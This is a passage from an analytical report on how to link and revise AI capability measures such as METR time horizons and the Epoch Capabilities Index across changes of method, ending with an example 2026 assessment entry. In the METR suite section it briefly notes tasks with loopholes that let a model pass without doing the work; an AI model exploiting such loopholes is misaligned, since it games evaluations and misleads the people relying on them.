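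3. Estimate the link and its error.
4. Publish the old and new values side by side for at least one edition, with the trend under each.
5. Archive the old vintage with its date, raw results and code, where readers can still find it.

Measuring the models twice takes the longest. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a single model, so a dozen models tested one after another would take three to six months. Work on a new method for an annual assessment's next edition therefore has to start soon after the last edition comes out.

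### How PISA and price indices do it

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The questions change from round to round, but the OECD can still tell governments whether their pupils have improved because every round reuses some questions from earlier ones. The OECD keeps these questions secret between rounds. If pupils do as well on them as their predecessors did, their average ability hasn't changed, however hard the new questions are. The OECD then uses item response theory to place the new questions on the old scale.

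The reused questions are only a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different link. Suppose four questions are reused, and the share of pupils who answer each one correctly changes by +2, +5, −1 and +6 points. The average gain is 3 points, but the changes vary enough that its standard error is 1.6. Since 2015 the OECD has estimated this link error by rescoring the previous round's answers with the new round's question difficulties and measuring how far countries' averages move from the published ones.

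The OECD publishes the link error for each pair of rounds and includes it in the standard error of every change over time:

standard error of a change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the ordinary standard errors of the two results. The link error for reading was about 5.3 points between 2012 and 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computers and the OECD changed its scaling method. Between 2018 and 2022 it was about 1.5 points. For a country whose average has a standard error of 2.5 points in every round, that makes a big difference:

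| Comparison of reading scores | Smallest change that is significant at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| Ignoring link error | 6.9 points |
| 2018 to 2022 | 7.5 points |
| 2012 to 2015 | 12.4 points |

A ten-point fall would therefore count as a real decline in 2022 but not in 2015.

All countries share the same link error, so it cancels out when the OECD compares one country's improvement with another's, but averaging over many countries doesn't reduce it. Likewise, when an AI assessment changes its tasks, link error matters little for comparing how fast developers improved, but a great deal for measuring how fast AI as a whole improved.

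Statistical offices use a simpler method, called chain-linking, for consumer prices. When households change what they buy, the office prices the old and new baskets of goods in the same month, then applies the new basket's percentage changes to the old index. If the index is 120 in that month and the new basket then becomes 3% more expensive, the next value is 123.6. Chain-linking relies on ratios, which suit prices because 3% means the same thing at any price level. Ratios also suit time horizons, which are measured in minutes of human work. But each new link adds its own error, so three links with independent errors of 5% each give a combined error of almost 9%.

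### A worked link

Suppose an evaluator replaces its task suite and measures three invented models on both versions:

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| B | 120 minutes | 150 minutes | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| C | 240 minutes | 312 minutes | 1.30 | 0.262 |

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios of new to old horizons is best, because a doubling and a halving then cancel out. The average here is 0.194, and e^0.194 is 1.21, so new horizons are on average about 21% longer than old ones. The logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.087. With three models, the standard error is 0.087/√3 = 0.050, or about 5%.

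Three models are too few to estimate their own spread well, so a 5% error still leaves a wide 95% interval for the ratio. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes plenty of data, and with three models it should be 4.3. The interval then runs from 0.98 to 1.51, so the evaluator can't rule out that the suites are equivalent. With a dozen models and the same spread, it would run from 1.15 to 1.28.

A new model, D, now reaches 600 minutes on the new suite. The evaluator has already measured C on that suite, at 312 minutes, so it can report that the best horizon has grown 1.92-fold. Converting C's old horizon with the link would give 291 minutes and 2.06-fold growth, but it would also introduce link error. The evaluator needs the link only for models that nobody can retest. If a retired model had a horizon of 30 minutes on the old suite, the link puts it at about 36 minutes on the new one.

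Even that may be wrong, because the ratios in the table rise with the horizon. A line through the three points, with both horizons on logarithmic scales, has a slope of 1.12, so each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.12 doublings on the new one. That line puts the retired model's horizon at 31 minutes instead of 36. Three models are too few to tell whether the slope really differs from 1. If it does, the new suite will show a doubling time about 11% shorter than the old suite does for the same models.

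### Percentages need a different link

Using the ratio between percentage scores to link an old benchmark to its replacement soon produces impossible results. Suppose a model scores 40% on the old benchmark and 20% on a harder replacement. The ratio implies that scores on the old benchmark are twice those on the replacement, so a later model that scores 70% on the replacement would have scored 140% on the old benchmark.

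The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Going from 90% to 95% raises successes by about 6% but halves failures. Log-odds avoid both problems. In the example, the first model's log-odds are −0.41 on the old test and −1.39 on the new one, a shift of 0.98. Adding 0.98 to the later model's log-odds on the new test gives an estimated score of 86% on the old test, which is at least possible. This assumes that the two tests have the same slope. Checking that takes several models with middling scores on both tests because, as Epoch AI notes, models with very different capabilities can get similar scores near 0% or 100%.

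Dividing a percentage does make sense when the aim is to correct a known ceiling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 at 43%. Epoch therefore counts 57% as a full score on that version and rescales the other scores to match, which turns GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% into 88%. The UN panel's best score in July was also 88%, so correcting the test could account for the entire 38-point rise. The rescaling assumes that models never earn points on faulty questions. If they sometimes do, 88% is too high for GPT-5.4 Pro and some of the rise was real. For models with results on both versions, Epoch uses only the results from the second.

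### METR's new task suite

In January 2026, METR moved from its original time-horizon suite of 170 tasks to suite 1.1, with 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition or human time estimate of 53 others. The remaining 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, kept their original form. Most of the tasks that METR removed or revised had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

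METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Its published comparison includes seven with both values:

| Model | Original suite | Suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
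| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

A single ratio would be a bad link for these data because the models' horizons moved in different directions. On average, the horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell by about half and those of the five newer models rose by 23%. Averaging all seven ratios as in the worked example gives 0.96, or almost no change. A line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons describes the change much better, with 1.26 doublings on suite 1.1 for every doubling on the original suite.

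The same steepening shows up in METR's doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) | 3.6-fold on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6-fold, now 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, now 17-fold |

Dividing 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, so the change of tasks is enough to explain the faster estimate for recent years. An assessment that had printed 165 days in one edition and 131 in the next without comment would have given governments the impression that AI progress was speeding up.

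METR notes that the new figure lies inside the old one's confidence interval. It also explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites have many tasks in common.

The unchanged long-run figure also needs care. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on suite 1.1, so its hybrid trend uses their original values. This in effect assumes that retesting would not have changed the horizons of the three weakest models, although those of the weakest models METR did retest fell by 35% and 57%. If retesting had also halved the three early horizons, there would have been roughly one more doubling between 2019 and late 2025, and the long-run doubling time would have been nearer 180 days than 196. The hybrid is a reasonable way to continue a long series, but its trend is stable partly because it reuses the early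 values. An assessment that copies it should draw the three early points in a different colour.

### Changing the software at the same time

METR also replaced its testing software, moving from Vivaria, which it had developed itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out how much that mattered, it ran some models in all four combinations of tasks and software. OpenAI's o3 had these horizons:

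| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. The share of the total change that came from the tasks therefore depends on which software is used to measure it, though some of the difference is probably random variation between runs. On the original tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria, and three other models showed no clear difference. On the new tasks, the three models that METR tested had nearly equal horizons under both. METR needed the four-way test to conclude that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change.

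### The March correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that limits extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, which equals as much as six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

Correcting a mistake is different from changing a method because the old values were wrong, so nobody should link to them or keep them in the chart. The maintainers should replace them all at once and record the date, reason and size of the correction. METR's update log gives the date and a one-line reason, but not the size. The series also kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1", which identifies the method but not the version of the data. Two charts with that label can therefore differ by a fifth, depending on whether somebody copied them before or after 3 March, and readers need the date to tell which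 values a chart uses.

METR keeps the original series online beside version 1.1, so readers can check the link between them. The suite it introduced in November 2026 needs another link, to version 1.1. METR could make it using models with well-measured horizons on suite 1.1, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, provided that the November tasks include enough short ones to measure those models again. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on suite 1.1, is of little use for this because its result there is only a lower bound, which can't give a ratio between the two suites.

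### The ECI changes with every refit

METR makes revisions occasionally, while Epoch AI revises the Epoch Capabilities Index routinely, because it fits all models and benchmarks together and refits them when new results arrive. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has retested it.

In June 2026, for example, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko gave Fable 5's score more exactly, as 160.87. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Fable 5 has 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7. Both scores rose by more than a point and a half, and the order stayed the same.

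The scale's two fixed points could explain this. If new data placed GPT-5 5% closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than before, Epoch would have to stretch the scale to keep them at 150 and 130. Every score above GPT-5's would then rise. Fable 5 would go from 160.9 to 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro from 160 to 161.6, which almost exactly matches the actual changes. New results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro could also have raised their scores. Still, stretching the scale would most change the scores furthest above the anchors, which an assessment's writers most want to quote.

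The frontier was rising by 14 points a year in Epoch's September analysis, so 1.6 points is another six weeks of progress. Comparing scores from different editions of the data can also produce a false record. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scores 161.6 in the September data, which is higher than the 160.9 Fable 5 had in June. But in the September data, Fable 5 is still almost a point ahead.

To avoid this, each edition should take every score in a comparison from one dated copy, including last year's models. The difference between two editions' headline numbers then splits into two parts:

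difference in published values = change within the new copy + revision of last year's value

The assessment should print both the original and the revised figures. Statistical offices also revise gross domestic product for years after first publishing it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive, ALFRED, where anyone can look up US figures as they stood on a past date. An AI assessment needs a much smaller archive, such as a dated folder with the data file behind each chart.

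Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* extended the series back to March 2022 by adding a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier analysis. The September analysis left that score out to use the current results directly. Either choice is defensible, but the two charts start at different dates and shouldn't share a trend line.

### Separating new settings from revised scores

Some ECI scores changed because Epoch AI changed what it counts as a model. Many models have settings that control how long they reason before answering. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI originally scored each setting separately and used GPT-5 at medium effort as the upper anchor. Epoch AI now takes a model's best score on each benchmark from any setting, and combines settings only for models with the same name and release date, so "GPT-5 = 150" no longer refers only to GPT-5 at medium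 effort.

Comparing an early copy, whose newest model dates from September 2025, with the data of September 2026 gives an idea of the effect:

| Model | Early copy | September 2026 | Rise from best early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 137.5 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 to 139.2 (four settings) | 141.8 | 2.6 |
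| o3 | 144.1 and 144.3 | 147.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 and 140.6 | 144.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 and 142.5 | 146.9 | 4.4 |

The four models with one early score rose by about one point on average, and the four with several early scores rose by 3.4. A fair guess is therefore that refitting added about one point, and combining settings may account for much of the rest of the 3.4-point rise. This is only a guess because the data also grew, from 39 benchmarks to 59 by late 2026, and the later benchmarks may suit some models better than others.

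Picking the best score raises a model's result even when the settings are equally good, because it favors lucky runs. If each score has a random error of three percentage points, the higher of two is on average 1.7 points too high, and the highest of four is 3.1 points too high. Scores are therefore inflated more for models tested in more settings. Epoch reasonably aims to capture the upper end of what each model can do, but an assessment should at least report how many settings the top score was chosen from.

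Claude Opus 4.1's scores of 138.6 and 144.4, if read as one series, would suggest a gain of 5.8 points, although the model did not change. Two of those points are the difference between its two settings in the early copy. The other 3.8 come from a mixture of refitting, new data and the new rule. Epoch could separate these effects with METR's four-way design, by applying the old and new rules to both the old and new data.

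### The switch to a Bayesian fit

The older method, used for the September data, chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The Bayesian model Barry announced gives the same result a different weight, so the switch affects the values as well as their uncertainty ranges.

Under least squares, a prediction error of five percentage points counts equally wherever it occurs. Epoch AI's new statistical model assumes less random variation near 0% and 100%. At an expected score of 95%, the typical variation is only 44% of what it is at 50%, so a five-point error there is as surprising as an error of more than 11 points at 50%. Results near the top of a benchmark can therefore affect an AI model's overall score more than before, and frontier models have many such results.

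The statistical distribution in the new model doesn't allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, a perfect score then implies an ECI of about 178, but it would imply about 189 if Epoch used 99.99% instead. In practice other benchmarks pull the estimate back, but Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters. It will matter more as perfect scores become common.

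GPT-6 Astra's 166 and Fable 5's 162.5 come from different copies of the index, so the difference between them is unreliable. An assessment that used the September data should ask Epoch to run those data through the new statistical model and publish both sets of scores. That would separate the effect of the new statistics from the effects of everything else that has changed since September.

The assessment should also check whether the series depend on each other. Epoch's list of benchmarks now includes METR's time horizons, so a correction by METR can change the ECI. If both move in the same direction after a revision, that may be partly because the ECI uses METR's results.

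### Keeping old models available

All of this depends on rerunning old models, and METR's experience shows how quickly that becomes difficult. METR left 19 of its 33 models out of the new series. Some were no longer public, others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that gives models their tools. METR could include an early GPT-4 model and o1-preview only because it had run the new tasks on its old software before OpenAI withdrew those models.

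Maintainers should keep a list of model retirement dates and test each model before it is retired on whatever new tasks exist, even drafts. They should also save every answer and action from each run so that a new grader can rescore old models, although saved runs won't show how an old model would have done on new tasks.

Open-weight models are the safest way to link scores from an old method to a new one. Anyone can store a copy of Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1, along with the software that runs it, and it will be the same model in ten years. A stored model is also a useful control, because if its score changes between two editions, something in the test set-up has changed. But open-weight models are usually behind the frontier, so they can't anchor the top of the scale.

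To keep testing closed models after customers lose access, an assessment needs agreements with developers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Evaluators also need permission to run retired models, at a known version and with the original settings. A few weeks of access each year to perhaps ten of them would be enough for most links. Governments that mandate the assessment are in a better position to ask for this access than the non-profits that do the testing.

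### When to end a series

Some changes are too large for the maintainers to link the old and new results, however carefully they follow the procedure. This can happen when the new test measures something different. PISA tested mathematics in 2000, but the OECD starts its mathematics trend in 2003, when it first tested the subject in full. The 2000 test covered too little of the subject to support a comparison.

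For AI, the bridge models allow two checks. The first is whether both methods rank them in a similar order. If the orders clearly differ, no formula can convert one scale into the other. The second is whether the models' scatter around the fitted line is small compared with a year's progress. METR's change passes both checks. All seven models in the table kept their order, and the typical scatter is a factor of about 1.3, compared with growth of 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold a year. The same can't be assumed for a move from software tasks to operating a computer by sight, where horizons are far shorter.

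A series also has to end if no model can be measured usefully by both methods. Imagine a successor to FrontierMath's Tier 4 on which GPT-6 Astra scores 30% and every earlier model scores zero. Astra has 98% on the old test, too close to the maximum to be informative, so no model can link the two tests. An intermediate benchmark that overlaps with both can sometimes link them, which is how the ECI connects primary-school arithmetic to research mathematics. Failing that, an evaluator could try running the strongest model with a small computing budget, to get middling scores on both tests. This is a last resort, because a strong model with limited computing may fail on different questions from a weak one.

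For cases between these two, the maintainers should apply the limit on link error that they announced at the start. If they want to detect a 20% change and the link alone is uncertain by 25%, they should end the series. The chart should then have a visible gap and a second line with its own axis. They should not rescale the new series to begin where the old one stopped, because readers would infer a link that nobody had measured.

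## Putting the measures side by side in an example entry for 2026

Assessors who have dated copies of their data, and links across each change of method, can put their measures in one table. They first have to decide whether the frontier means models on public sale, models that only approved customers can use, or models still inside the companies, because this choice changes almost every figure.

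### Which models count

Epoch AI and METR both tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and in May 2026 METR published a time horizon for it of at least 16 hours. Epoch's September data for the ECI, however, contain no Mythos model. A side-by-side plot would therefore show a restricted model at the top of METR's chart but only public models on Epoch's.

Claude Fable 5 raises a different problem. Anthropic began selling it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal interrupted Epoch's testing. Assessors using a mid-June cut-off would have had to decide whether the frontier had moved back to GPT-5.5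 Pro, which is 0.8 ECI points lower.

Public and restricted versions can also be the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two differ only in their safeguards. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that pass a verification programme can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders could test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and that Fable 5's filters blocked some of their prompts. The public score on cybersecurity tasks could therefore be far below what approved customers get from the same model.

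The following rule would deal with these cases:

- The main series follows models that any member of the public can pay to use. A model joins on its first day on sale and stays in the series if it is later withdrawn, because a withdrawal changes who can use the model and not what developers know how to build.
- Restricted models go on the same chart with hollow markers and no trend line, provided that an outside evaluator tested them by the same method. For risks such as cyberattacks, this is the line governments should read first.
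- Unreleased models go in a separate panel under the developer's name. Their scores often come from internal scales. Anthropic's version of the ECI, for example, takes most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch's public data, but most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own.
- Releases and results count up to 30 November each year, which is already where the safety report's February 2026 edition stops.

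The date has to stay fixed because records come in jumps. These are the gains in the record ECI score over different 12-month periods, all from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Twelve months ending | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 20.0 |
| 15 September 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 13.4 |
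| 1 December 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 16.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 |

Moving the cut-off by two weeks removes a third of the first gain, because OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. A minister who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that progress had slowed sharply. An assessment should therefore print the slope of a fitted trend beside the yearly gain.

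### Whether progress sped up

Acceleration is a good test of whether the measures agree, since governments ask about it and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already given three answers. The Panel writes in one place that "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities", in another that progress is accelerating "in some areas", and in a third that it is "potentially accelerating".

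The panel's main evidence is two charts. In one, the top ECI score rises by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. In the other, METR's time horizon doubles every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

The panel adapted both from an analysis by Epoch AI, which reported accelerations of 90% and 40%. The panel's figures match these, since going from 8.1 to 15.3 is an 89% increase and going from 6.6 to 4.6 months makes the doublings 43% more frequent. The panel rounds the 43% up to "almost 50% faster" in its heading, which overstates it somewhat.

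Two things are missing from the panel's version, one of which is the age of the data. The top model in Epoch's table is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the chart the UN published in July 2026 probably contains no models from 2026. That would also explain why its time-horizon axis stops at four hours, so the chart most likely shows horizons at 50% success.

The other is a warning that the slower of the two rates depends heavily on estimates from before 2023. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 to get a long enough "before" period, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any of these early estimates.

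### How the split changes the answer

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared two kinds of model instead of two periods, and found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models. The table shows these rates alongside the UN's figures and two other ways of splitting the index. The second and fourth rows use the September data and give simple rates, calculated from the first record score in each period to the last.

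| How the data are split | Slower or earlier rate | Faster or later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At April 2024, with models back to December 2021 | 8.1 points a year | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| At April 2024, with models from March 2023 only | 1.3 | 16.1 | 12 |
| Non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning models only, before and after GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |

The twelvefold acceleration in the second row is too uncertain to quote. It compares GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo a year later, and GPT-4's 90% interval alone is more than nine points wide. But it shows how much the UN's 8.1 depends on the uncertain early models.

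Splitting the data by date also mixes a jump in scores with a change in slope. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch's trend line was at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for non-reasoning models. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A line fitted from April 2024 onward includes both the gap and the new trend, so its slope is steeper than 14 points a year.

Splitting by model type removes the jump, but Epoch treats every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The slow line for non-reasoning models therefore ends just as developers were turning to reasoning models, and nobody knows how it would have continued.

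The last row matters most for a 2026 entry. Every way of splitting the data shows a speed-up in 2024, but there is no sign of another between the first reasoning models and the summer of 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be an exception. In November, Stewart reported that it scored 174, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch's September trend line implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range. The score also comes from the new Bayesian version of the index, and scores were drifting upwards even before that change. Fable 5.1 had 164 when GPT-6 Astra took the record with 166, but by 23 October Stewart listed Fable 5.1 at 166, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 above it. Some of the apparent jump to 174 may therefore be revision, and one model would be weak evidence for a new trend anyway.

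### Evidence that points elsewhere

In April 2026, Epoch AI followed up the chart the UN borrowed with a more careful analysis. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted held-out results up to six months ahead. On the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several steadily steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or has been accelerating continuously.

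The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning puzzles in WeirdML, did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to grade automatically, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

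The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a fit that puts the start of the faster time-horizon trend in February or March 2024, at least six months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Several non-reasoning models also lie on the faster trend line. Epoch dates the change in the same series to October 2024. Assessors can write that the speed-up came at around the same time as reasoning models, but not that reasoning models caused it.

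Even METR's 50% and 80% time horizons show different trends. *METR Time Horizons* argues from the 50% horizon that growth had reached about tenfold a year, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Readers replied that the 80% horizon shows little progress after GPT-4, a steep climb up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope.

The developers' accounts are also hard to reconcile. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International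 reported. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These claims could all be true. Faster research does not have to make capability grow faster if something else is slowing down. Growth in computing power may be slowing, since chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023 and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in the latest year. But outsiders can't inspect Google's index, so its steady trend should carry less weight than Epoch's.

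Text-prediction error gives yet another date for the acceleration. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI sped up. The loss then fell quickly in 2026, while the ECI continued on its linear trend.

### What agreement is worth

The ECI and the time horizon move together. Ho and colleagues' R² of 0.85 is one sign of this, and a simple calculation also supports it. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. METR's estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days, which is also 4.3 months.

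*METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that training compute and time horizons both used to grow three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons have grown much faster since 2024, so the earlier relationship is a poor guide to how far additional compute will extend them now.

Correlations like these are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. A harder test is whether two measures agree about particular models. In the September data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but on METR's suite 1.1, Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes and GPT-5's was 214. That gap is more than half a doubling, which would be equivalent to about three ECI points.

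The measures also share material. Epoch's mathematics index uses FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are both in the ECI, and the ECI now includes METR's horizons too. Even where the tasks differ, the same companies train their models on the same kinds of work, so a burst of training on code would lift all three. A rough formula gives the number of independent measures that a set of overlapping ones is worth:

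independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of measures and r is the correlation between their errors. If r were 0.5, the three measures that accelerated would provide as much evidence as one and a half independent measures. Nobody has estimated r for these series, and it could well be higher. A measure from outside programming and mathematics would add more evidence than a fourth coding test would.

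### The example entry

The entry below applies the rule for public models. A real entry would take every ECI value from a single copy downloaded on 30 November. This example uses the copy from 1 September, in which this year's and last year's models are scored by the same method. Rows for inputs, developers' own figures and opinions are labelled so that readers don't mistake them for independent measurements of capability.

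| Measure and producer | Latest value | Earlier value, same method | Uncertainty | Breaks in method | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5), on 1 September 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5), on 1 September 2025 | Gain of 9.3 to 15.8 points (90% interval) | New statistics in November 2026, so Fable 5.2's 174 starts a new line | Public models kept improving at the pace they have held since late 2024. |
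| Software time horizon at 50% success (METR) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 5.3 to 66 hours for the latest value (95% interval) | Correction in March 2026, which the earlier value predates; new tasks in November 2026 | The best measured public model could handle software tasks roughly ten times as long. |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from Epoch AI data) | 45% (spring 2026) | 8% (16 months before) | About ±2 points from sampling alone | None known, but doubts about the chemistry and biology answers | Models answer far more expert questions, though faulty ones may distort the score. |
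| Staff tasks at Epoch AI (Hong) | None of six models met the employee standard (November 2026) | None; testing began in October 2026 | Few tasks, from one employer | None known | The models that lead the index still fall short of a professional's standard there. |
| Developer's figure: loss on OpenAI's own code (OpenAI) | About 0.76 (a 2026 model) | About 0.90 (2025 models) | Not stated | Possible change of tokeniser before 2025 | OpenAI's models predict its code better, which says nothing about other companies. |
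| Input: capacity of all AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2.6 times the mid-2025 level (mid-2026) | 1, by definition | Depends on estimates of chip sales | None known | Developers and their customers have far more computing power to use. |
| Opinion: share who think AI's impact by 2040 will most likely rival electricity's (Forecasting Research Institute) | 53% (spring 2026) | 38% (nine months before) | 264 people, the same both times | None | Experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact. |

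The text beside the horizon row should caution that the shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a little over eight hours instead of 12. The entry should therefore be no more precise than "roughly ten times". It can use GPT-6 Astra's newer reading instead only once it also includes an earlier model's result on the November tasks.

The doubts about Humanity's Last Exam come from a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research. It found that roughly 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

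The Artificial Analysis index is missing for a similar reason. The company moved the index to version 5 on 27 October, adding two benchmarks and upgrading three others, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). To show any change, the entry would need a 2025 model's score on version 5.

Artificial Analysis' page for the current leader, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes for each task in the index. The cost is worth copying into future entries because a finance ministry would interpret a record that takes $27 of computing per task differently from the same record at 30 cents.

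### A summary that a government could quote

> The best AI models on public sale improved substantially between 2025 and 2026. On an index that combines dozens of tests, they advanced about as fast in the year to mid-2026 as in the year before. Progress had sped up in 2024, around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. In February 2026, the best public model tested could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, compared with about one hour a year earlier. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. A model released in November 2026 scored above the trend, but it is too early to tell whether progress is speeding up again. Most of this evidence comes from programming, mathematics and science. When one research organisation tried the leading models on its own staff's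 work, none met its standard for an employee.

On the IPCC's confidence scale, the evidence supports high confidence that public models improved, medium confidence that progress sped up in 2024, and low confidence in any statement about a second speed-up in late 2026.

### Wordings that the data do not support

- **"AI became 8% more capable."** This divides 162.5 by 150. The ECI has no true zero, so percentages of it are meaningless.
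- **"AI progress is accelerating."** The present tense needs evidence from 2026, and until November the index followed a straight line. "Sped up in 2024" is accurate.
- **"Progress slowed from 20 points to 12.5."** The larger figure includes the arrival of reasoning models, which happened to fall inside that 12-month period.
- **"The index jumped from 162.5 to 174 in five months."** Epoch changed its statistics between the two readings and had already been revising scores upwards.
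- **"Three independent measures confirm the acceleration."** They share benchmarks and lean towards the same subjects.
- **"AI can now do a week of human work."** The reading covers tidy software tasks with automatic grading, at a success rate of one in two.
- **"The world's most capable AI scored 162.5."** Developers have stronger models that they have not released. The sentence should begin "The best publicly available model that Epoch AI had scored".
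- **"AI is speeding up because it now builds itself."** METR's estimate covers one company in one month, Google has given two different accounts, and no public series separates AI's own contribution from that of extra chips and staff.
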